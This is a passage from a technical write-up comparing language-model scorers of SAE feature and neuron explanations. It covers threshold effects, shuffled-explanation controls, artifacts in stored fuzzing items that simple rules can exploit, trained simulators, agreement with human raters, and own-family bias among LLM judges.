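The gap between Gemini and Llama is unlikely to be due to chance. A scorer that accepts 80% of activating texts and rejects 90% of the others has a standard error of about 0.08 on a single feature, largely because each non-activating text counts for 0.1 of the score. The standard error of the difference between two such scorers is about 0.005 over 500 features and 0.016 over 50. The gap of 0.052 over 500 features is ten times its standard error, but the gap of 0.017 between the two Gemini models on the first 50 features could easily be chance.

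It is less certain that the scorers judged identical explanations, because Neuronpedia often has several for one feature. Feature 1 of this SAE has three. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "words related to piers", Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote "the proper noun 'Pier'", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to specific locations or entities related to piers". A text about a wooden pier fits the first explanation but not the second. Chen examined the explanations for 49 of the first 50 features and found at least two for each, 105 in all.

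Chen kept the explanation with the most runs for each feature but does not state that every run in the averages scored that explanation. Two details suggest that they did. The larger sample has exactly one Gemini run and one Llama run per feature, as expected if each model scored a single chosen explanation. For another feature of the same SAE, Neuronpedia shows a score for GPT-4o mini's explanation but none for GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The three scorers probably used the same test texts too, since Chen counts 16 unusually marked texts for each of them on the first 50 features.

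If the explanations did differ, they would account for part of the gap in scores. That part is probably small in an average over 500 features. With the scorer fixed, Paulo and colleagues found median fuzzing scores of 0.75 for explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.76 for Llama 70B and 0.75 for a human. Explanations by competent writers would therefore have to differ far more than these did to produce a gap of 0.05.

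A gap between two scores for a single feature can come from the wording of the explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues kept Gemini Flash as the scorer and only paraphrased the explanations, without changing their meaning. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For fuzzing it was 0.24 on Pythia-160M and 0.27 on Apertus-8B, a larger open model, so most of the variation came from other sources. Before comparing two stored scores for one feature, a researcher should check that both runs used the same explanation, word for word.

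Chen found that a rule that ignores the explanation outscores all of these models, so a higher score on these runs does not show that Gemini is better at using explanations.

### Thresholds for saying yes

In detection and fuzzing, a scorer needs a threshold for how well a text must fit the explanation to get a yes. Suppose two scorers would both grade the fit of five texts as 0.9, 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1, but one answers yes above 0.5 and the other above 0.4. They disagree only about the third text. If the feature is active on the first three texts, the stricter scorer misses the third and gets a balanced accuracy of 0.83, while the other gets 1.0. If the feature is active on only the first two, the scores are reversed.

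Neither threshold is better for every explanation. If an explanation is too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'" for a feature that is also active after "won't", borderline texts tend to be activating, so the lenient scorer is more accurate. If it is too broad, borderline texts tend to be non-activating, so the strict scorer is more accurate. Two scorers with different thresholds can therefore have similar average scores but disagree about many individual features.

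The detection prompt of Paulo and colleagues leaves more to the scorer than their fuzzing prompt does. It gives no explicit rule for partial matches, whereas the fuzzing prompt requires every marked token to fit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B had similar medians in both protocols, but Claude's scores were more spread out in detection. EleutherAI also found that Llama and Claude gave similar detection scores in its 2024 tests. Neither result establishes that the two models gave the same answers on the same texts.

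Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answer options, gives more direct evidence of how much a threshold can matter. Chen ran it on the first 50 features and set the threshold at 0.5 in advance. In fuzzing its balanced accuracy was 0.797, close to Llama's 0.790. But its AUROC was 0.949. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one, and it does not depend on any threshold. If the values in each group follow normal curves of equal width, the best possible threshold would give a balanced accuracy of

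$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 0.949 this is about 0.88, which is higher than the score of either Gemini model. In detection, Jev's AUROC was 0.893, for which the formula gives 0.81, and its actual balanced accuracy was 0.803. So a threshold of 0.5 suited Jev in detection but cost it about 0.08 in fuzzing.

This estimate is rough because each feature has only five non-activating texts, and because the threshold was chosen after seeing the answers, which makes the result look better than if it had been chosen beforehand. The stored runs also do not record which tokens were marked. Chen had to rebuild the marks from the website's code, so Jev may have received different marks from Gemini and Llama.

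Thresholds do not explain the gap between Gemini and Llama in the stored runs. For the first 50 features, Chen reports how often each scorer accepted activating texts whose central token was marked. Nearly all activating texts were marked this way, so each scorer's rejection rate on non-activating texts can be estimated from its acceptance rate and balanced accuracy.

| Scorer | Activating texts accepted | Non-activating texts rejected (calculated) | Balanced accuracy |
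|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.790 |

A stricter scorer should accept fewer activating texts and reject more non-activating ones. Llama accepted fewer activating texts than Gemini, but it also rejected slightly fewer non-activating ones, a difference of about nine answers in 250 that may be chance. So Llama seems to have been worse than Gemini at telling correct marks from incorrect ones on this task. One possible cause is the rule that every marked token must fit. According to Chen's reconstruction, activating texts had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and a scorer that doubts the less obvious one has to reject the whole text.

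### When most texts lack the concept

The judges that Puri and colleagues compared with GPT-4o differ as one would expect from different thresholds for labeling a concept as present. Llama 3.3 70B matched GPT-4o on 92.6% of the clear cases and 88.7% of the texts without the concept, while GPT-4o mini matched it on 79.3% and 93.4%. Llama labels the concept as present more readily, so it finds more of the clear cases but also accepts more texts without the concept.

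Llama 3.3 70B was the lenient judge here, whereas Llama 3.1 70B accepted fewer activating texts than Gemini in the stored fuzzing runs. The versions, comparison models and prompts all differ, so Llama models can't be called lenient in general. A threshold is specific to a model and prompt.

The effect on a score depends on the share $\pi$ of test texts that contain the concept. If we assume for simplicity that GPT-4o is always right and that any other rating counts as the opposite answer, Llama's accuracy is $0.926\pi + 0.887(1-\pi)$ and GPT-4o mini's is $0.793\pi + 0.934(1-\pi)$. Llama is more accurate when $\pi$ is above about 0.26, and GPT-4o mini is more accurate when it is below. The table also gives precision, the share of yes answers that are correct.

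| Texts with the concept | Accuracy, Llama 70B | Accuracy, GPT-4o mini | Precision, Llama 70B | Precision, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 7.5% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The first row has the same mix as the stored fuzzing runs, and the second has the same mix as the experiments of Paulo and colleagues. The third has the same mix as the texts that GPT-4o rated either 0 or 2 in the comparison by Puri and colleagues. In every row, balanced accuracy is 0.91 for Llama and 0.86 for GPT-4o mini.

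Balanced accuracy therefore favours Llama's pattern even when most of its yes answers are wrong. This is acceptable for comparing explanations, but misleading for using the explanation and scorer to search a large collection for texts with the concept. Paulo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of texts activate a typical SAE feature. At 0.01%, only about one in 1,200 of Llama's yes answers would be correct, and about one in 830 of GPT-4o mini's.

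The same errors affect responsiveness, the measure of how well a feature's activations separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Let $c$ be the share of texts in the concept group that lack the concept, and $m$ the share of texts in the other group that contain it. If the feature separates the two kinds perfectly and the misplaced texts have the activations of the group they really belong to, then

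$$G = 1 - c - m$$

When the concept is rare, $c$ matters far more than $m$, because even a small error rate on the many texts without the concept puts many wrong texts in the small concept group. Of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0, Llama rated about 27,500 differently and GPT-4o mini rated about 16,100 differently. If a third of these received a 2, as assumed earlier for Llama 8B, the concept group would contain about 9,200 wrong texts and 18,300 right ones for Llama, and about 5,400 wrong and 15,600 right for GPT-4o mini. Even if every missed concept text ended up in the other group, $m$ would be below 0.02 for both models. A feature that should score 1.0 would then score about 0.66 with Llama as the judge and 0.73 with GPT-4o mini.

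So the strict judge gives the higher score, even though it misses more texts that express the concept. The texts that GPT-4o rated as partly expressing the concept could change this result. Llama gave about 17,000 of them a different rating, and GPT-4o mini about 13,700. Any that received a 2 would join the concept group, and their effect on the score would depend on whether the feature is active on them.

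### Jev, GPT-4 and Llama 8B as simulators

In one comparison of simulators, the scorers certainly judged the same material. OpenAI published the explanations, test texts and true activations for the neurons it studied, along with GPT-4's predicted activation for every token. Chen sampled 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and ran two other simulators on the same explanations and texts. The scores are pooled correlations, each computed over all tokens of all test texts for a neuron.

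| Simulator | Mean score | Neurons on which it beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 | 256 of 400 |
| GPT-4 (published simulations) | 0.160 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.125 | 182 of 400 |

Jev's lead over GPT-4 is too large to be chance. Llama 8B's mean is lower than GPT-4's, but that difference is less clear ($p = 0.08$), and Llama scored higher on nearly half of the neurons. GPT-4's mean is well above its median of 0.099, so a minority of high-scoring neurons raise the mean. GPT-4 also wrote the explanations, as Bills and colleagues describe, but still scored below Jev.

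A pooled correlation can give the same score to scorers with different abilities. Suppose a feature has activations 0, 0, 8, 0 on one text and 0, 0, 0, 0 on another. Scorer E predicts 2 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second, so it identifies the text that activates the feature but not the position. Scorer F predicts 0, 5, 5, 0 for both texts, so it narrows the activation down to two positions but doesn't distinguish the texts. Both scorers get a correlation of 0.38.

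Chen separates these two abilities by splitting the correlation into two terms, which can be written as

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between activations and predictions within texts, after subtracting each text's average from both. $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' average activations and their average predictions, weighted by text length. $B$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. Scorer E's score comes entirely from the second term, and scorer F's comes entirely from the first.

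Jev leads GPT-4 by 0.037, and 0.027 of this comes from the between-text term. Its predictions vary more from text to text ($\sqrt{\hat B}$ averages 0.393 against 0.296), and its text averages match the true ones better ($r_b = 0.322$ against 0.270). This helps on OpenAI's test sets, which mix strongly activating texts with random ones. On a set made up only of activating texts, much of Jev's lead could disappear. A researcher who wants to know which texts a feature responds to has good reason to count the between-text term. For one who wants to know which words set the feature off, the within-text correlations are more useful to compare. Jev is still ahead on these, but by less (0.165 against 0.143).

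Where most of Jev's score comes from can depend on the texts. In Chen's test of 49 SAE features on ordinary web text cut at random positions, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from within texts and 0.045 from between them. Llama 8B's score was 63% of Jev's on the OpenAI neurons, 59% on the web text and 81% on the texts stored by the website, so a conversion factor estimated on one set of texts would be wrong on another.

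Jev's lead over GPT-4 also disappears in rank correlation, which compares only the order of the tokens. The average was 0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4 ($p = 0.051$). Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few tokens with large activations, while rank correlation gives the many weakly active tokens equal weight. Rank correlation also ignores the spacing between predicted values. If the true activations are 0, 1 and 2 and a scorer predicts 0, 1 and 4, the rank correlation is 1 but the Pearson correlation is 0.96. The two families may therefore differ mainly in how they rate whole texts and strong activations, and little in how well they order the rest.

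The format of the question also matters. Jev's score came from a ten-level scale, and it fell by 0.019, about half of its lead over GPT-4, with only two levels. Jev was also given the whole text, while GPT-4 was given only the part before each token, but Chen tested this on 100 neurons and found almost no effect (0.182 with the earlier part only, 0.185 with the whole text).

How the predictions were read out may also have affected the simulation scores of Paulo and colleagues. Claude's median score is above Llama 70B's upper quartile, so the two distributions clearly differ. But Claude had to simulate one token at a time, while a locally run Llama could use the all-at-once method. If the two models did use different methods, part of the 0.04 gap between their medians is due to the method.

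### Testing candidates from different families

We can't tell from these comparisons which family is best today, because the Gemini, Llama, Claude and GPT models in them date from 2025 or earlier, and Chen ran no current closed language model as a simulator. Models of the same type can also perform very differently. Chen tested two open models that, like Jev, choose between fixed answers, and they scored 0.012 and 0.000 on the same 400 neurons.

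A pilot needs more features when the candidates are close. In Chen's pilot on 40 neurons, Jev was 0.025 ahead of GPT-4, which could have been chance ($p = 0.27$), and only the run on 400 neurons settled the question. The difference between the two simulators had a standard deviation of about 0.12 across neurons. With that much variation, a paired test needs about 85 neurons to detect a gap of 0.037 80% of the time, and about 290 to detect a gap of 0.02.

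Price and repeatability may decide between models with similar scores. For 100,000 features with 100 short texts each, Chen estimates that detection costs $58 with Jev, compared with the $588 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for Llama 70B. Simulation with the ten-level scale costs $2,222, compared with $3,600. But Jev's developer does not disclose its architecture or training data, so Chen could not rule out that it had seen OpenAI's published scores in training. Jev's answers also vary slightly when Chen repeats identical requests: fewer than 10% of the token values were identical, although the old and new values correlated at 0.995 or higher. Because a provider can change or withdraw a closed model, a researcher who needs to reproduce scores years later has the advantage with an open model such as Llama of being able to keep a copy.

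A pilot should record separately how often each candidate model accepts activating texts and how often it rejects non-activating ones. If one candidate accepts more activating texts but rejects fewer non-activating ones than another, the two probably have different thresholds. If a candidate returns probabilities, the researcher can set its threshold on one group of features and test it on another, which avoids relying on a badly placed default or fitting the threshold to the test answers.

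## Checking that a scorer reads the explanation and agrees with people

The scorer that gives higher scores in a pilot is not always the better one. Its scores may be higher because it applies the explanations more accurately, but also because it guesses what a vague explanation was supposed to mean or uses clues in the test texts that have nothing to do with the explanation. A researcher can test for guessing by comparing the scorer with people, and for unrelated clues by giving the scorer the wrong explanations.

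### Shuffling the explanations

In a shuffled-explanation control, the texts and the true activations stay the same, but each feature gets another feature's explanation. A scorer that relies on the explanation should then drop to chance. Any score above chance comes mostly from the texts. Scorers can differ in how much they get from the texts alone, so each scorer needs its own control.

Chen ran the control for several scorers. The encoder in the last row is a small network of 22.7 million parameters that Chen trained to predict where features are active. Its shuffled score is calculated from Chen's statement that the encoder kept 31% of its original score.

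| Scorer and protocol | Test material | Real explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, simulation | Web text, 49 SAE features | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simulation | Web text, 49 SAE features | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev, simulation | OpenAI's texts, 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Jev, detection | Neuronpedia's texts, 50 SAE features | 0.803 | 0.504 |
| Trained encoder, simulation | Neuronpedia's texts, 100 SAE features | 0.526 | 0.16 |

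On web text, Jev's and Llama 8B's scores both fall almost to zero. Jev's score drops by 0.318 and Llama 8B's by 0.175, so Jev's higher score there comes from making better use of the same explanations.

The two open fixed-answer models that got 0.012 and 0.000 on OpenAI's neurons did not score clearly above their shuffled controls ($p = 0.37$ and $p = 0.057$). Without the control, a researcher using either model could have blamed the explanations for the low scores. Jev's score of 0.197 on the same neurons shows that the explanations do contain usable information.

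Paulo and colleagues report a similar control for their usual scorer, Llama 70B. With randomly assigned explanations, its median score was 0.51 in both fuzzing and detection and −0.02 in simulation. Their comparison of Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Claude does not include this control for each scorer, so part of any gap between their scores could come from the texts.

The control works better for averages than for single features. In fuzzing, the middle half of the random-explanation scores was between 0.45 and 0.57. If the scorer had guessed independently on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, the middle half would have been between about 0.48 and 0.52. Some wrong explanations evidently fit a feature by accident, perhaps because they are vague enough to fit many texts. A quarter of the features scored 0.57 or more with an unrelated explanation, so a score of 0.57 for one feature is weak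 evidence that its explanation is right.

A scorer can pass the shuffled-explanation control and still be inaccurate. Under the error model for small scorers, a scorer that flips 30% of its verdicts still gives shuffled explanations 0.5, but it gives 0.66 to an explanation that should score 0.90. Its errors show up as a small difference between its real and shuffled scores.

The control is also easy to pass, because another feature's explanation usually concerns a different subject. A scorer that picks up only the general subject of an explanation would do well on the real ones and fall to chance on the shuffled ones. A harder version would swap explanations between similar features. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding similar features by comparing the directions that the SAE uses to rebuild the model's activations. They propose this as a source of difficult non-activating texts, since many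 current explanations can't tell similar features apart. If two scorers get the same swapped explanations and one's score drops much less, that scorer is probably paying less attention to the details of the explanations.

### Rules that ignore the explanation

Shuffling measures how much one scorer depends on the explanations, but not how much the test items themselves reveal the answers. Chen measured that by scoring simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the text.

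Most of Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing items for GPT-2 small are 17-token windows cut around the feature's strongest activation, so that activation is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating texts. In these texts, the software marks every token with at least 0.3 of the text's maximum activation, which nearly always includes the ninth. In the non-activating texts it marks random positions, but it resets the random number generator each time, so the marks land in the same places and almost never on the ninth token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers 1 whenever the ninth token is marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 features, while the stored language-model scorers average 0.838.

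A scorer can also get the answer from the number of marks. Non-activating texts have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9, because the software uses different criteria for the two. A rule based only on this count scores 0.969.

Chen also derives how well any rule of this kind can do. Let $D$ be the largest difference, over all possible sets of mark patterns, between the share of activating texts with a pattern in the set and the share of non-activating texts with one. Then

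$$BA_{\max} = \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

If both kinds of text have the same mix of mark patterns, $D$ is 0 and no such rule can beat chance. A score of 0.979 means $D$ is at least 0.96, so the marks almost completely separate the two kinds of text.

The 0.979 figure depends on Chen's reconstruction of the marks. If the marks in the non-activating texts fell at random places instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the stored scorers ($p = 0.16$). The counting rule is safer evidence because it does not depend on where the marks fall.

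None of this proves that the language models used these clues. Chen looked at the few texts where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. The three scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of 11 activating texts with no mark on the ninth token, and rejected all five non-activating texts with a mark there. The rule would have done the opposite, although there were very few such texts. The counting clue is harder to dismiss, because all three scorers were somewhat more accurate on features where the counting rule worked well (rank correlations of 0.30 and 0.31).

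This limits what we can learn from the gap between Gemini and Llama in the stored runs. Gemini may be better at applying explanations, or it may be more sensitive to the number of marks, and we can't tell which from those items. A scorer that relied entirely on the marks would look better than either model.

Comparing scorers on stored texts can be badly misleading, as Chen's trained encoder shows. Chen trained it on stored texts from 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on stored texts from 100 others. Jev scored 0.478 on stored texts from 49 features. On web text cut at random positions, the encoder scored 0.193 and Jev 0.331. The encoder had learned much of its skill from the way the stored texts were cut. An identical network that Chen trained without any explanations scored 0.438 on the stored texts, 83% of the encoder's score.

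The encoder's results also show why shuffling explanations is not a sufficient check on its own. The encoder kept only 31% of its score with shuffled explanations, although a network can reach 83% without explanations. A wrong explanation probably draws the predictions towards the wrong words, which hides how well a scorer can do from the texts alone. A researcher who compares scorers should therefore check both the shuffled score and the best simple rule on the same items.

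Other test sets have clues of their own:

- Neuronpedia's newer runs on Gemma 2 2B use longer texts with the strongest activation anywhere, so the ninth-token clue is gone. The counting rule still scores 0.981 there, against 0.794 for the stored scorers.
- EleutherAI's current scoring software, delphi, always marks the same position in non-activating texts. A rule that rejects any text with a mark at that position scores 0.978.
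- OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting 1 on every token of those texts and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160 or Jev's 0.197. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so this does not explain its score. It does show that recognising the right texts is enough for a score in this range, without any skill at finding the right words.

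Detection avoids the problem of marks because the scorer sees plain text. For simulation, cutting the texts at random positions removes most of the position clue. On Chen's web text, the best single position for all features scored 0.015, while choosing the best position for each feature using the true activations scored 0.171. Jev beat this per-feature baseline on 38 of 49 features. Llama 8B beat it on only 25, so although it passes the shuffled control, it can't be distinguished from this tougher baseline.

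For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each non-activating text the mark pattern of a randomly chosen activating text for the same feature. By the formula above, a rule that uses only the marks would then do no better than chance on average. Chen has not built or tested a set of texts marked this way.

### Simulators trained for the task

A researcher can train a model to simulate instead of prompting a general model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, to score descriptions of that model's neurons. They wanted a faster simulator, since a prompted one has to be large and needs a long prompt.

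They describe the trained simulator as "a proxy for human judgment", but they did not train it on human judgments. Its training targets were the neurons' real activations on each token, rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They trained it in two stages:

1. Take about 2,100 neurons, pair texts for each with a randomly chosen description from a language model, and train the simulator to predict the activations.
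2. Use this simulator to pick the best description for each of 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and train a second simulator on those.

Training raised the scores considerably, to about 1.6 times those from a much larger prompted model. Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions of 100 neurons with the final simulator, an 8B model, and with a prompted Llama 3.1 70B. Automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with the prompted model. Descriptions by a human expert averaged 0.55 and 0.34, respectively.

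It was also cheap. Scoring 25 descriptions for each direction of all 458,752 neurons cost $5,174, or about $23 per 100,000 descriptions. Paulo and colleagues estimated that simulation with a prompted Llama 70B would cost $3,600 per 100,000 features, for a roughly similar amount of text.

Higher scores may still not mean that the simulator reads descriptions better. Choi and colleagues warn that it can learn patterns linking descriptions to activations that make no sense to people, and can then favour descriptions that people find less clear. Of five candidate descriptions for one neuron in their report, the highest-scoring, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" scored 0.08. The simulator seems right here, since the fragments do look like the real pattern. But a trained simulator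 could also learn that certain phrases in a description usually go with certain kinds of neuron, which people reading the description would not know.

Choi and colleagues found that the scores of human and automated descriptions of the same neuron are correlated under both simulators. They call this a good sign but no guarantee that the simulator matches human preferences. The correlation mainly shows that some neurons are harder to describe than others. They report no shuffled control, which would show how much the simulator has learned about neurons in general.

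Transluce, the lab behind this work, has since released a simulator for explanations of Llama 3.1 8B features. It predicts each token's activation from a text and an explanation, but it requires Transluce's own software. Anyone who uses it on another model's features should first run the shuffled control on those features, because the simulator may have learned patterns that hold only for the model it was trained on.

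### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well an explanation fits a text as 1 (unrelated), 2 (vaguely related), 3 (present but incomplete) or 4 (the explanation describes the activation of the tokens). The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 texts, with at least five texts per explanation. The table shows the rank correlation between the average human rating and each automated score.

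| Protocol | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

The passage on human ratings does not name the scorer, but it was probably Llama 3.1 70B, as in the study's comparison of protocols on 800 explanations. The study therefore compares protocols, and its results can't be used to judge whether Claude or Llama agrees better with people.

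With only 81 explanations, fuzzing's lead is uncertain. If the scores correlate with one another as they did on the 800 explanations, a rough test of its lead over either simulation or detection gives a $p$ of about 0.1. The much lower figures for surprisal and embedding are unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of texts may also favour fuzzing. The wording of the rating scale suggests that people saw texts on which the feature was active. If so, they could judge whether the explanation covers the feature's active cases (recall), but not whether it wrongly covers other texts (precision). *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises most human studies of neuron explanations for showing people only the most strongly activating inputs. Such a panel would give top ratings to the explanation "the word 'stop'" even for a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Fuzzing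 is similarly lenient, because most of its wrongly marked tokens would be words other than "stop". Part of its agreement with people could come from this shared weakness.

Bills and colleagues also hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations. OpenAI reports that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. That result compares GPT-4 with people as explainers, so it does not show which scorer agrees best with people.

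To choose between several current scorers, a researcher would need human answers to the same yes-or-no questions that the scorers receive. I know of no study that compares current scorers this way, although one may exist. The comparison of judges by Puri and colleagues has the right design, but it uses GPT-4o as the reference instead of people.

### When people misread explanations

Human ratings are an imperfect reference because people misread explanations too. They skim, get tired and interpret loose wording differently. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) say that crowd-sourced ratings are often noisy and expensive, which makes the results unreliable, and propose a cheaper and more accurate procedure.

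Human raters' mistakes limit how much an accurate scorer can agree with them. If a rater answers 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, a perfect scorer agrees with that rater on 90%. A scorer that also gets 10% wrong, independently of the rater, agrees on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ of them. But a scorer that makes exactly the rater's mistakes agrees on 100%, so the scorer with the highest agreement is not always the most accurate.

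Using several raters reduces the effect of random mistakes. If three people each get 10% of the answers wrong at random, their majority is wrong on about 3%. A majority vote does not help when most people misread an explanation in the same way. Agreement between raters is also a useful benchmark. If two people give the same answer to 85% of the questions, a scorer that matches each of them on 84% is about as close to them as they are to each other.

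Raw agreement depends on how often each side answers yes, so Cohen's kappa is a better measure. It corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sides answered independently, each with its own rate of yes answers. If both answer yes half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. If both answer yes to only 10% of the texts, $p_e$ is 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.17.

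The most informative texts are those on which the scorer correctly predicts the feature but most people do not. If the explanation is "expressions of persistence" and a strong scorer accepts "We won't stop" but most people reject it, the explanation does not communicate the feature. If the explanation is "'stop' after a contracted 'not'" and people reject the same text because they don't recognise "won't" as a contraction, the explanation is accurate and the people have made a mistake. Someone has to read the explanation to tell these cases apart.

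Human answers deserve the most weight when people will read the explanations. When a language model will use the explanations to find or sort texts, accurate prediction of the feature matters more.

When prediction is what counts, the model under study can serve as the reference. Atkinson and Feucht describe the ablation score of Bills and colleagues, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

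$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{JSD}(\text{output with simulated activations},\ \text{normal output})]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{JSD}(\text{output with the mean activation},\ \text{normal output})]}$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged here over the tokens of each text $x$. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the neuron's average activation. Because this score takes a lot of computation, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

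## Keeping the explainer and the scorer apart

Researchers often use one model family both to write explanations and to score them. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 score explanations that GPT-4 had written, and *From Input to Output* uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro for both steps. The scorer may then give an explanation a higher score than an equally capable model from another developer would. This difference is the own-family advantage. If it is about the same for every feature, it raises all the scores in a pipeline by a similar amount and has little effect on how the features rank. It matters much more when comparing explainers, because a scorer from one explainer's family can bias the result towards that explainer.

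### Why a family may score its own explanations higher

A model may give higher scores to explanations worded like its own. One explainer might write "occurrences of 'stop' following a negative contraction" and another "'stop' after a contraction such as 'don't'". The two mean the same thing, so a scorer that prefers one of them is responding to style.

An explanation can also score higher because the explainer and the scorer interpret words the same way. Puri and colleagues give an example of a habit that could cause this. A language model may name only the concept when it describes a feature for a concept in English, but add the language when the same concept is in another language. An explainer with this habit might write "greetings" for a feature that responds only to English greetings. A scorer with the same habit would take the word to mean English greetings and correctly reject "bonjour",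 while a scorer without it would accept "bonjour" and give the explanation a lower score.

The explainer and scorer may also make the same mistake. Suppose a feature responds to past-tense verbs such as "ate", but the explainer mislabels them "past participles". A scorer that confuses the same terms will predict that the feature responds to "ate" and not to "eaten". Its predictions match the feature, so the wrong explanation scores well. A scorer that uses the term correctly will predict the opposite, and the low score will reveal the mistake.

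If the scorer prefers an explanation for its wording, the effect on the score is measurement error, whatever the explanations are for. If the explainer and scorer read an explanation in the same way but others don't, that shared reading is useful when models from the same family will later use the explanation, for example to search text, but the score overstates how well it works for anyone else. If the two models share a blind spot, the explanation is wrong and will mislead every reader who takes it literally.

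### Rating an explanation and predicting from it

A judge's preference for certain wording affects the score most when the judge rates the explanation directly. If the judge reads an explanation beside some activating texts and gives it a mark out of five, a half-point preference for the wording raises the score by half a point.

In detection, the feature's activity decides which of the scorer's answers are right. Suppose the scorer likes the wording and therefore says yes more readily, by a share $\delta$ of the texts of each kind. If it used to accept a share $p$ of the activating texts and reject a share $q$ of the others, its balanced accuracy becomes

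$$\frac{(p+\delta)+(q-\delta)}{2} = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

which is what it was before. The extra correct answers on activating texts cancel the extra mistakes on the others. Simulation has a similar safeguard, since raising all the predictions by the same amount or the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged.

The cancellation is not perfect, because a scorer's greater willingness to answer yes may affect one kind of text more than the other, as with any shift in its threshold. The preference also affects plain accuracy when the test set is unbalanced. EleutherAI's detection set, for example, has 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts, so switching from no to yes on 10% of each kind raises accuracy by $(5-2)/70$, or about 0.04.

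When the explainer and scorer interpret an explanation the same way or share blind spots, prediction scores rise because the scorer's answers match the feature more often. So evidence that judges favor text from their own model family is only partly relevant to detection, fuzzing and simulation, which score predictions.

### Family preference among judges of ordinary answers

Family preference is hard to measure because a family of models may rate its own answers highly when they are in fact good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. Judges from four families of open models compared answers in pairs: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Every judge saw every pair of families in both orders for 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers, so a judge and the model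 it judged could share a family but were never the same model.

A judge's support for a family is the average credit it gives that family's answers, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The better way to test whether a judge favors its own family is to compare its support for that family with the other judges' support for the same family, rather than with its own support for other families. The last column of the table is calculated from the support figures.

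| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Own-family advantage | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen and Yi have the same advantage, but the obvious test makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased. This is because the test doesn't separate answer quality from the judges' behaviour, and Qwen wrote the best answers while Yi wrote the worst. Across the four families, the test's results correlate at 0.95 with answer quality.

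The average advantage was 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084). To check that it did not come from quality differences that only the judges could see, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to a regression on the items that people had also judged. The same-family coefficient barely changed, from 0.370 without the verdicts to 0.382 with them. The two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the items, so small differences in quality could still contribute.

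They also measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, using the probability the judge assigned to every token. Answers from the judge's own family were about twice as probable per token as the others. Adding this measure to the regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This is consistent with judges preferring familiar wording, although some other factor could make an answer both predictable and highly rated.

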